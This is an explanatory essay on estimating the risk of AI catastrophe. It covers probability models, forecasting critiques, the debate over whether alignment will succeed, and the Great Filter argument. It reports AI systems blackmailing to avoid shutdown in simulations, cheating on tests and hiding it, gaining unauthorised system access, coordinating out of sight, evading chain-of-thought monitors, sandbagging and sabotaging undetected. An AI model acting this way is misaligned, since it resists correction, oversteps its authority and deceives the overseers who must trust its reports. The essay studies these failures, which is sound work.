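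Carlsmith also multiplies probabilities to reach the chance of catastrophe, but the choice between the two methods can change the estimate, because people are wary of speculative stories. One method uses a story about how AI destroys humanity, and the other uses stories about how humanity survives. Suppose a sceptic gives 10% to any specific claim about the far future. If she gives 10% to each step of a four-step story about catastrophe, she arrives at a risk of one in ten thousand. If she is equally sceptical of four stories about survival, she arrives at a risk of 66%, the chance that all four fail.

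Cappelen and colleagues say they chose survival stories partly to put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. Carlsmith guarded against the opposite bias by rewriting his premises as reasons why humanity will be fine, and he got the same answer. But he kept his probabilities consistent across the two versions, so the agreement is not much of a check. A reader new to the question would learn more by estimating the risk separately in each form and seeing whether the results conflict.

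### When the layers fail together

The easiest mistake to make with either model is to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. Another invented example shows how large the resulting error can be.

Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and nobody knows which. Each of the four layers works 90% of the time if it is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. The risk is then 0.01% in the easy case and 65.6% in the hard one, which averages to about 33%. Somebody who considers the layers one at a time will give each a 50% chance of working and wrongly conclude that the risk is 6.25%.

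The mistake was to use 50% four times. If the first layer fails, the problem is probably hard, so the second layer has only an 18% chance of working. If that fails too, the third has an 11% chance, and if all three fail, the fourth has a 10% chance. Multiplying the failures (0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.9) gives the correct 33% chance that all four fail. The formula in *AI Survival Stories* does require these conditional figures. But it is much easier to write 50% in every column than to imagine that three layers have already failed and work out what that implies about the fourth.

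One layer of safety can also make another less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is hurt, so nobody pushes for a ban. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may barely affect the chance of a ban. But they think safety researchers should put more effort into turning accidents and near misses into political action.

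A donor who looks at only one layer could therefore overestimate what a project achieves. For the moderate optimist, raising the chance that oversight works from 50% to 60% cuts the risk from 6.25% to 5%. But if the same work also makes the world complacent and lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 40%, the risk falls only to 6%, so four-fifths of the benefit is lost.

### Do many steps make the answer too low?

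Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the error he sees in long chains of probabilities the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and sets out how it might affect his own figures. If a person doesn't fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, they will treat the steps as less connected than they are, as in the easy-or-hard example, and the product will be too small.

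People also dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% cannot get more than 26% from a six-step argument, or more than 7% from a twelve-step one, even if every step is certain. The conclusion can also come true in a way that the listed steps don't cover. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident.

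Carlsmith accepts the last point and calls his total a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe. Otherwise he replies that some events do require many things to happen, and that an argument with fewer steps can hide them. He also tried using three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this proves little, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

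The charge is a good reason to suspect that a product of many probabilities is too low, but not a reason to think that a gut estimate is more accurate. Someone who announces "10%" has made the same judgements about incentives, difficulty and human reactions, but nobody can check them. A long list of survival stories can also make the risk look too low. Each extra story lowers the estimate, so ten stories with a 10% chance each bring it down to 35%.

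### The typical risk and the average risk

Carlsmith used a single figure for each premise, although he was very unsure about most of them. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates argues that accounting for this uncertainty greatly changes the estimated risk. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using six questions adapted from Carlsmith's. The answers were all conditional on somebody inventing AGI, and they excluded disasters that people deliberately order an AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

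Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each was the product of six answers, one drawn at random from the respondents' answers to each question. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or more. The geometric mean, a kind of average that very small values pull down heavily, was 1.6%.

The low figures come from multiplying probabilities. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of about 1.3%, and even a sixth step that is certain leaves it there. One low probability therefore keeps the total low, however high the others are. Bates borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had applied it to the number of alien civilisations. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

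To decide how to act, we need the ordinary average of the possible risks rather than their geometric mean. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The geometric mean is 1.7% and the ordinary average is 15%. If there were 1,000 planets, half with each risk, about 150 would be destroyed. An insurance company that relied on the geometric mean would charge premiums to cover only 17 losses and would go bankrupt.

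Expected deaths depend on the ordinary average, which stayed at around 15% in Bates's simulation. It should not have moved far, because when the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, however widely people's answers vary.

Mixing different respondents' answers causes a separate problem, because people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others. Suppose one person gives 90% to all six steps and another gives 30%. Their totals are 53% and 0.07%, which average about 27%. If we shuffle their answers together, most of the resulting forecasts match neither person's beliefs, and the average falls to under 5%. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and leaves the fix to a better statistician.

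The spread is still useful to know. If we could discover cheaply whether the risk is 0.1% or 30%, we could avoid both wasted precautions and fatal neglect. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out. The most informative of the six questions was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

The value of an effort also depends on how well it works at each possible level of risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, and a project would halve it in the first case but do nothing in the second. The expected gain is 0.025 percentage points, whereas halving the 15% average would suggest a gain of 7.5 points. A donor needs the average *reduction* across the possible cases, which nobody can calculate from the average risk alone.

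Bates doesn't treat the 1.6% figure as a reason to relax, and thinks most work on AI risk that was cost-effective before the analysis still is. Bates would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if a doctor put the chance of dying at 1.6%.

### Whether the numbers carry any information

Narayanan and Kapoor think the inputs to this arithmetic are meaningless, which would make the arithmetic pointless. They first made the case in 2024 and reposted it in 2026, commenting that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everybody would ask for the evidence. They think people should also ask for evidence when they hear forecasts about AI.

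A forecaster could base an estimate on past cases. Insurers predict a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and even unusual political events have rough precedents. People have tried to find precedents for extinction by AI in animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main things we are unsure about.

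A forecaster could also base a probability on theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can likewise use physics and past observations to get a usable probability of an asteroid impact. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. The numbers Carlsmith attaches to his premises are his own judgement, though the premises may look like such a theory when he lays them out in order.

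The remaining question is how far to trust the forecaster's judgement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, approvingly quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that averaging many experts' estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one. For most kinds of forecast, we could answer this objection by checking the experts' record, but there is no such record for forecasts of extinction.

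The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion from the disagreement among forecasters in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026). One group of nine gave a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave far lower figures for 2100. Véliz thinks predictions vary so much because "we are clueless". But she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and if she can judge one estimate to be better than another, the estimates contain at least some information.

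Harford has a different complaint, that even an accurate number may not help. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. They may well have been right about the amount, but they hadn't considered whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. He wonders whether the ritual of swapping p(doom) estimates helps people start a serious conversation about AI or avoid one.

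Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar argument, though it is less hostile to analysis than its title suggests. It calls for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe, along with the assumptions and mathematics behind the numbers. Readers can do that with Carlsmith's list, but not with a bare "10%".

### Acting without a reliable number

Carlsmith responds to people who distrust all such forecasts that our actions often express "bets" about the future even if nobody has made an explicit prediction. Suppose a government will normally pay up to $1 million to save a life, and a safety measure costs $80 billion (both figures are invented). The measure is worth buying if it saves at least 80,000 lives in expectation, which is one hundred-thousandth of the world's population. If the government turns it down as poor value, it is acting as though the measure would lower the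 probability of extinction by less than 0.001 percentage points, though it may never have written that number down.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), illustrates how hard it is to avoid probability. They say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities and aim to describe the median outcome. But a median outcome has as much probability on one side as on the other, so even describing it makes a rough claim about what is likely.

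Still, the argument from implied bets shows only what the government would have to believe in order to refuse, not whether that belief is correct. It also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection, which is that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that they can reasonably reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would burden people who may think the danger is imaginary, and a researcher's feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor justification to offer them. But Narayanan and Kapoor limit their case to public policy. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, who presumably include donors deciding where to give.

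Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value reasoning about pandemics but not about existential risk from AI. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they say it has been highly effective at exposing how badly the world prepares for pandemics. A panel warned in 2019 that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Some measures avoid the dispute because they are worth their cost for ordinary reasons. Better defences against pandemics, for example, may also make it harder for someone to kill billions of people with the help of AI, but nobody needs a p(doom) to justify them.

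For other measures, a rough range may be enough. Suppose the $80 billion measure removes a tenth of the risk. It would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 1%, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and by 4 points if it is 40%, the top. Both reductions are far above the 0.001 points needed (treating the catastrophe as extinction), so the government can decide without a more precise estimate of the risk.

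This works only if the whole range falls on one side of the threshold. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below one in a million. If they are right, the same measure achieves less than a hundredth of what it would need to. The government then has to decide how much weight such low estimates deserve, rather than simply taking a midpoint. Carlsmith's range came from his own high and low guesses, so a critic who finds his 5% baseless has no reason to trust his 1% either.

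The most promising reply is to forecast things that we will live to see, such as the smaller disasters in the automated forecasts that Harford likes. If a forecaster expects one AI disaster costing a billion pounds in the next five years, we can compare that with the number that happen. Splitting the argument into steps also helps, because some of Carlsmith's premises would come true well before the catastrophe. One is that AI systems seeking power cause $1 trillion of damage, which would be hard to miss. Forecasters who had given that premise a low probability would then have a clear reason to raise their overall estimate of the risk.

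Smaller incidents are harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Harford suggests that this "unsettling" hack may be why the public suddenly took notice of p(doom). The writers in Breakthrough Journal agree that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, but see little evidence that they acted of their own volition. So people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it makes Carlsmith's fourth premise more likely.

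Skill at forecasting small disasters also may not carry over to extinction. A forecaster could predict every cyberattack and market crash for the next decade and still not know whether humans can control a system much cleverer than themselves. A poor record on small disasters would be a good reason to ignore someone's p(doom), but a good record would be much weaker evidence that their p(doom) is right.

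## Why some expect alignment to succeed and others expect it to fail

People who expect alignment to succeed and people who expect it to fail are divided over whether humans can control a system much cleverer than themselves. Most of them agree that today's systems behave fairly well and that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. They disagree about how much we can infer from the behavior of today's systems about the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

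### The case for failure

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, makes the best-known pessimistic argument. It begins with how developers make modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, without writing goals into it, and they mostly can't tell from those numbers why the system produces what it does. Many different goals would lead to the same scores, so a good score doesn't show which goal the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and once they were clever enough they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

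A strong enough AI system could stop its developers from correcting it. Developers therefore have to test their alignment methods on systems that can't take over, then rely on those methods for the first system that can. If the methods fail then, no one will be able to try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to fail. In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", a stage at which a system's abilities extend to many new kinds of problems but its good behaviour does not. One reason to expect this is that false beliefs about engineering make the things a system builds break, but a system can have bad goals and still be right about everything else.

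Many people first object that AI doesn't want anything. Gowers said this to Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation in January 2025. He now counts his arguments from that time among the initial objections that already have standard answers. The standard answer to this one is that a chess program has no feelings about winning but will still beat you. The argument that AI is dangerous only requires a system that reliably steers towards some result.

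### The case for success

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, came close to the pessimists' view in early 2025. He recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that some new models lied a lot, one was prone to cheating on programming tests, and most would blackmail people in simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down. This made him nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

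Anthropic measures alignment mainly by automated auditing, in which one AI model places another in a scenario that tempts it to misbehave and a third judges how it behaved. On this measure, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 did far better than those it released in May, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Leike was most impressed by how little work the improvement took. Anthropic's researchers added some training examples and adjusted some rewards, and blackmail and similar behaviour fell to "essentially 0".

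He calls this alignment "on easy mode", because humans can still read and understand what the models do. Under his plan, humans need only build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. That model can then work on aligning its stronger successors, so humans don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he was also optimistic because for many tasks, including alignment research, it is easier to judge an answer than to produce one.

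### A middle view

Hubinger works at the same company as Leike and is much more worried, though he also thinks current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses a scale of difficulty drawn up by his colleague Chris Olah. Alignment might be as hard as building the steam engine, which people got working by tinkering. It might instead be as hard as the Apollo programme, which took an enormous organised effort, or as hard as P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

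Hubinger expects developers to manage if all the remaining problems are as easy to see as the present ones. But he thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out the Apollo level, because the hardest problems haven't arrived. Humans can still check what models do, and developers have done little training on tasks that last for months or years. A system trained to run a company would be rewarded for gathering money and influence. Enough of that training might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, which would have a reason to behave well until its developers stopped changing it. Hubinger considers this the most worrying route to catastrophe. He has become less worried that a model will become misaligned just from learning to predict more and more text.

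### Whether there are second chances

Developers do get second chances with present systems. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and they did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incidents as serious. In its simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

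The fall from 80% to 30% should raise our estimate of how well developers can reduce a failure once they know about it, although Anthropic warns that results from a simulation may not hold in the real world. The incidents should lower our estimate of how often developers will find a failure in advance. Anthropic's audits before release found no sign of misbehaviour this serious, and it discovered a January incident only in August.

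Neither side has to give up its main claim. The models in these incidents were too weak to prevent anyone from correcting them, so a pessimist will say the incidents are irrelevant to a system strong enough to do so. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so the incidents do little to support the prediction that AI systems will develop secret goals. They make damaging accidents look more likely, but they don't show that an accident would lead to a permanent loss of control.

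OpenAI's agents misbehaved on a larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. A study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found a similar but milder weakness in teams of AI agents, which produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. These two cases should make us less confident that a system that behaves well alone will behave well in a group. An optimist can reply that people contained the agents and learned from the attack, which is how engineers make most technologies safe.

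### Whether good behaviour carries over to stronger systems

Scores on many alignment tests are improving as models become more capable, which is evidence against the view that greater capability by itself ruins alignment. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says that model has the best score so far on its automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The model is also much less likely than other recent models to overstep its instructions or do something hard to reverse.

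The results should clearly raise the chance that ordinary training will keep the next few models in line. How far they should raise the chance of success with a superintelligence depends on how surprising they would be if alignment were eventually going to fail. Suppose someone is 50% confident that alignment will stay manageable. She would expect results this good 95% of the time if it will, and 70% of the time if it won't, since weak systems may behave well either way. By Bayes' rule, her confidence rises to only 58%:

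$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.70} \approx 0.58$$

If she replaces the 70% with 30%, her confidence rises to 76%. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* leans this way. He argues that the older pessimistic theory predicted that artificial intelligence would look like ruthless optimisation, but real models look much more like people, so the theory has already failed one test.

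Hubinger would presumably keep the figure high, because recent misaligned models were easy to catch. They wrote their bad intentions in their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. He suspects that much of their behaviour, such as melodramatic blackmail, came from imitating fictional AIs. A more capable model could instead imitate what it guesses a real superintelligence would do, and a misaligned superintelligence would presumably be better at hiding its intentions.

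The tests may also be measuring the wrong thing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, raises three concerns about one of Anthropic's assessments. A model may not write down all of its reasoning, it may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and most of the evaluators are models from the same family, which may share its assumptions. Leike has some evidence on the second concern. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 good at recognising tests, the model recognised fewer tests and also behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, its behaviour should have got worse.

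Less reassuringly, OpenAI also found that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol did, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without getting caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong post, questions whether some of the model's improved behaviour is good news, since a model that had become better at hiding misbehaviour would also be flagged less often.

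OpenAI's findings should therefore raise the estimated chance that alignment works and lower the estimated chance that human oversight would catch a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each starts at 50%. If powerful AI arrives, the chance that both fail is 25%. If alignment rises to 55% and oversight falls to 40%, the chance that both fail is 0.45 × 0.60, or 27%, so the overall risk has gone up slightly even though the model is better aligned.

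Progress from one model to the next isn't guaranteed either. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during the tests. Anyone who had simply extended the trend line should now be less confident. An optimist can point out that OpenAI found the problem before the release.

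Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". It lists as a limitation of this argument that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Soares's sharp left turn is an extreme case of such a change, and no amount of experience with earlier models could rule it out.

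### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Leike's plan fails if AI can't do useful alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that it can. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five copies of the model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read the literature, propose a way to retrain a small AI model, and write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. It would then train the small model for about half an hour and post the score for the other copies to learn from.

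To rule out methods that only appeared to work, Chen and colleagues disqualified any that made the small model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

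The agents also did better than 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures the humans tackled, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Choosing the top score this way exaggerates how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The agents' cost advantage is clearer, since five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the processors, while one human cost $1,200 for eight hours.

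A second experiment came closer to what Leike has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full process closed 72% in the released version of Opus 4.8.

We should now think it more likely that AI can quickly repair failures that people already know how to measure. The study is much weaker evidence that AI can solve problems whose answers nobody can mark, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that alignment research includes "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to check, such as deciding whether a mass of evidence shows that a system is safe. Even if no AI sabotages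 the work, its conclusions may contain mistakes that convince both human and AI reviewers. Developers who trusted those conclusions would release a misaligned system believing it was safe, whereas developers who find no solution at least know they have failed. Geoffrey Irving, who compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, co-wrote the paper.

A reader of *Alignment is not solved* adds that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time. All five miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in five if they are copies of one model and always miss the same errors.

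Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. He replies that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, and that they could have models replicate the most interesting results many times. This only partly answers the reader's objection, because replication catches random errors but not errors that recur in every replication.

In the August study, Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In about two-thirds of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score ("it's just a lottery", one wrote). In others, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, so an optimist can say the safeguards worked. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid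 detection, and the monitor relied partly on their written reasoning, which OpenAI found less revealing in Astra than in Sol.

Hubinger supports handing over as much research as possible to AI but thinks humans must still work on the hard problems themselves. Developers have to align the automated researcher before they can trust it, and that may require solving some of those problems. People who have never tried to solve a problem also find it hard to judge an AI's attempt.

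### Whether there will be time

Even a good automated researcher needs time to work. Leike thinks companies have begun to automate AI research in general, so capabilities may soon improve much faster and leave little time to align what comes next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks capabilities are already improving faster than alignment techniques, even though those are improving too, so the risk keeps rising. He considers the absence of a disaster so far only modest evidence against this. Anthropic's own rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment has also risen, from "very low" when it released Opus 4.8 to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

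Chen and colleagues give a reason why alignment might fall behind capabilities. Their agents learned quickly because each experiment took about half an hour, so one processor could run 48 a day. Some failures may appear only when a system works on a task for days. If each experiment takes two days, the same processor can run only 1/96 as many. Capabilities may be easier to test, so automation could speed them up more.

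However, Anthropic reports in the same system card that Opus 5.5 is "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that AI has not lastingly doubled the pace of development. This should lower the probability of a sudden jump in the next few months and slightly raise the chance of success. Pessimists aren't reassured by the present pace, because they expect the jump to come when some later model is capable enough to cause it.

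The time available also depends on companies' choices. In August 2026 OpenAI said that many training and testing jobs involving Astra would stay paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and that it would move safety work first. Together with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, this should raise the probability that a company will slow down when its own tests give alarming results.

Even if one company limits a risky technique, its competitors may not. Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the model several times so it can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent alarmed them more than Astra itself, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI,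 urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard, since "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

### Success by default and success through effort

The progress of 2025 took deliberate work. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release, and blackmail disappeared after researchers trained against it. Leike says it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as clever. Models evidently don't become good simply by becoming capable. Still, a company has commercial reasons to fix a model that lies to customers or deletes their files, and it would do some of this work even if nobody cared about extinction.

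Some researchers think further effort could greatly reduce the risk. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try" and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring it down to 7%. Soares is far more pessimistic but partly agrees that effort matters. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the parts of alignment he considers central, above all how to aim a powerful system at any chosen goal. He calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily hard on a purely technical level.

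Commercial pressure works best on failures customers can see. A company would lose no business over a model that behaved perfectly until nobody could stop it, so extra effort probably matters most if the hard problems are hidden but solvable. The figures below illustrate this using Olah's scale. They are invented, and assume that somebody builds powerful AI.

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Success by default | Success with extra effort | Added to overall chance of success |
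|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 40% | 95% | 97% | 0.8 points |
| Apollo | 40% | 20% | 60% | 16 points |
| P versus NP | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0.2 points |

Extra effort raises the overall chance of success from 46% by default to 63%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the Apollo row.

Suppose good news leads us to move 20 percentage points of probability from Apollo to the steam engine. The chance of success with extra effort rises to about 70%, but the effort adds only 9.4 points, because alignment would more often have succeeded anyway. If bad news leads us to move the same 20 points from Apollo to P versus NP, the chance of success with extra effort falls to about 51%, and the effort adds 9.2 points, because alignment would more often fail despite it. In both cases, a donor's money would achieve about half as much as before.

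## The Great Filter as a reason to think existential risk is high

Astronomers have found no trace of another civilisation, and some people take this as evidence that civilisations like ours rarely last. Their argument doesn't depend on how AI works or on forecasts about it, so if it is sound, it is a separate reason to think existential risk is high.

### Hanson's argument

The standard version is in *The Great Filter* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson. It goes as follows:

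1. There are a huge number of places where life could start. About a billion trillion stars are close enough for their light to have reached us.
2. A civilisation that could spread through space would often do so, and others could see the results.
3. Nobody has seen any such results.
4. So at least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads visibly must be extremely improbable.

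Hanson calls the improbable step or steps the Great Filter. He lists nine stages, which begin with a suitable star system and a molecule that can copy itself, such as RNA. Next come simple cells, complex cells, sex, and organisms made of many cells. The last three are big-brained animals that use tools, humanity's present stage, and an explosion of colonisation. He says the list is incomplete.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Hanson defends it by pointing out that life on Earth has spread into every place it could live. A few adventurous people could start an expansion even if everyone else preferred to stay at home. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom 2008) describes probes that could land on a planet, build copies of themselves and send them on to other stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in our galaxy within a couple of million years, and at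 a hundredth they would need about twenty million. The galaxy is roughly ten billion years old, so a civilisation could collapse many times and still have had time to get here. Settlers would probably change what they found, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors, which would alter the starlight.

Aliens might be hiding, might have lost interest in expansion, or might have destroyed themselves, but each explanation works only if it holds for nearly all civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) points out that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain why we see no aliens, because 1% of a very large number is still large.

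The filter may be early, among the steps humanity has already passed, or late, among those still ahead. An early filter would be good news, because the hardest steps would be behind us. The easier it was for life to get this far, the more likely the filter is late, and the worse our prospects are. In *Re: The Great Filter* (1996), a message to a mailing list, Hanson calculated that if the filter is ahead, humanity has only a 1 in 10^20 chance of starting an expansion.

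### Why the silence doesn't reveal which step is hard

Hanson uses an example about locks to explain why we can't identify the hardest step from how long each one took on Earth.

If you have one hour to pick five locks by trying combinations at random, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, you will almost always fail. In the rare cases where you open all five, the two easiest locks take about their usual time, but the other three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average. The fifth lock takes no longer than the fourth in these cases, although it is ten times harder, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time.

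Life on Earth also had limited time to complete the steps that led to us, and we can only look back on them because it completed them in time. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If there were several hard steps, they should be spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, even if some were much harder than others.

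Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biology. As an illustration, he takes nine hard biological steps and adds two that either happen or don't: getting the right kind of planet around the right kind of star, and humanity surviving to spread. If each of the eleven steps cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 100, together they cut it by a factor of 10^22, which is enough to explain why we see no other civilizations. On these figures, humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving to spread.

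But the figures would match what we see in the sky nearly as well if humanity were certain to succeed. The other ten steps would then each have to cut the number by a factor of 158 instead of 100. Nobody knows the difficulty of any of them nearly that precisely, so we can't tell from the silence alone whether humanity has a 1% chance of success or is nearly certain to succeed.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

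Bostrom hopes that probes find Mars completely dead. If life had started independently on two planets around the same star, it would presumably have started on millions of others in the galaxy, and the origin of life could not be the filter.

Suppose, for illustration, that the filter is a single step, with a 50% probability that it is the origin of life, 40% that it is a later step we have passed, and 10% that it is still ahead of us. If a probe then found microbes that arose independently, that would rule out the origin of life, and the other two probabilities would double to 80% and 20%. Bostrom says that finding fossils of an animal with a backbone would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover", because it would rule out nearly all the past steps.

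Finding no life on Mars would be only slightly good news. Suppose Mars had a 20% chance of developing life if life starts easily, and almost no chance if it doesn't. Finding none would then lower the probability of a late filter from 10% to 8.9%. Finding microbes could also be very weak evidence of a late filter because, as Hanson notes, life may have started on one planet and travelled to the other.

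### Counting observers

Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, argued in *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* that we already have strong evidence for a late filter, because we exist. She relied on the self-indication assumption, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. (Its abbreviation, SIA, has nothing to do with SIAI, the institute.)

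She explains the self-indication assumption with a coin toss. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. You know only this and that you exist. Under the assumption, heads is twice as likely as tails, because heads gives you two chances to exist instead of one. Many people think the probability of heads should still be 50%.

Grace then imagines three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the middle stage. Exactly one planet reaches the last stage, wherever the filter is. If the filter comes before our stage, one planet reaches our stage, but if it comes afterwards, all three do. The filter could be in two places before our stage or one after it, and she starts by treating all three places as equally likely. She then weights each place by the number of planets with observers at our stage. The weights are 1, 1 and 3, so the probability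 of a late filter rises from a third to 60%.

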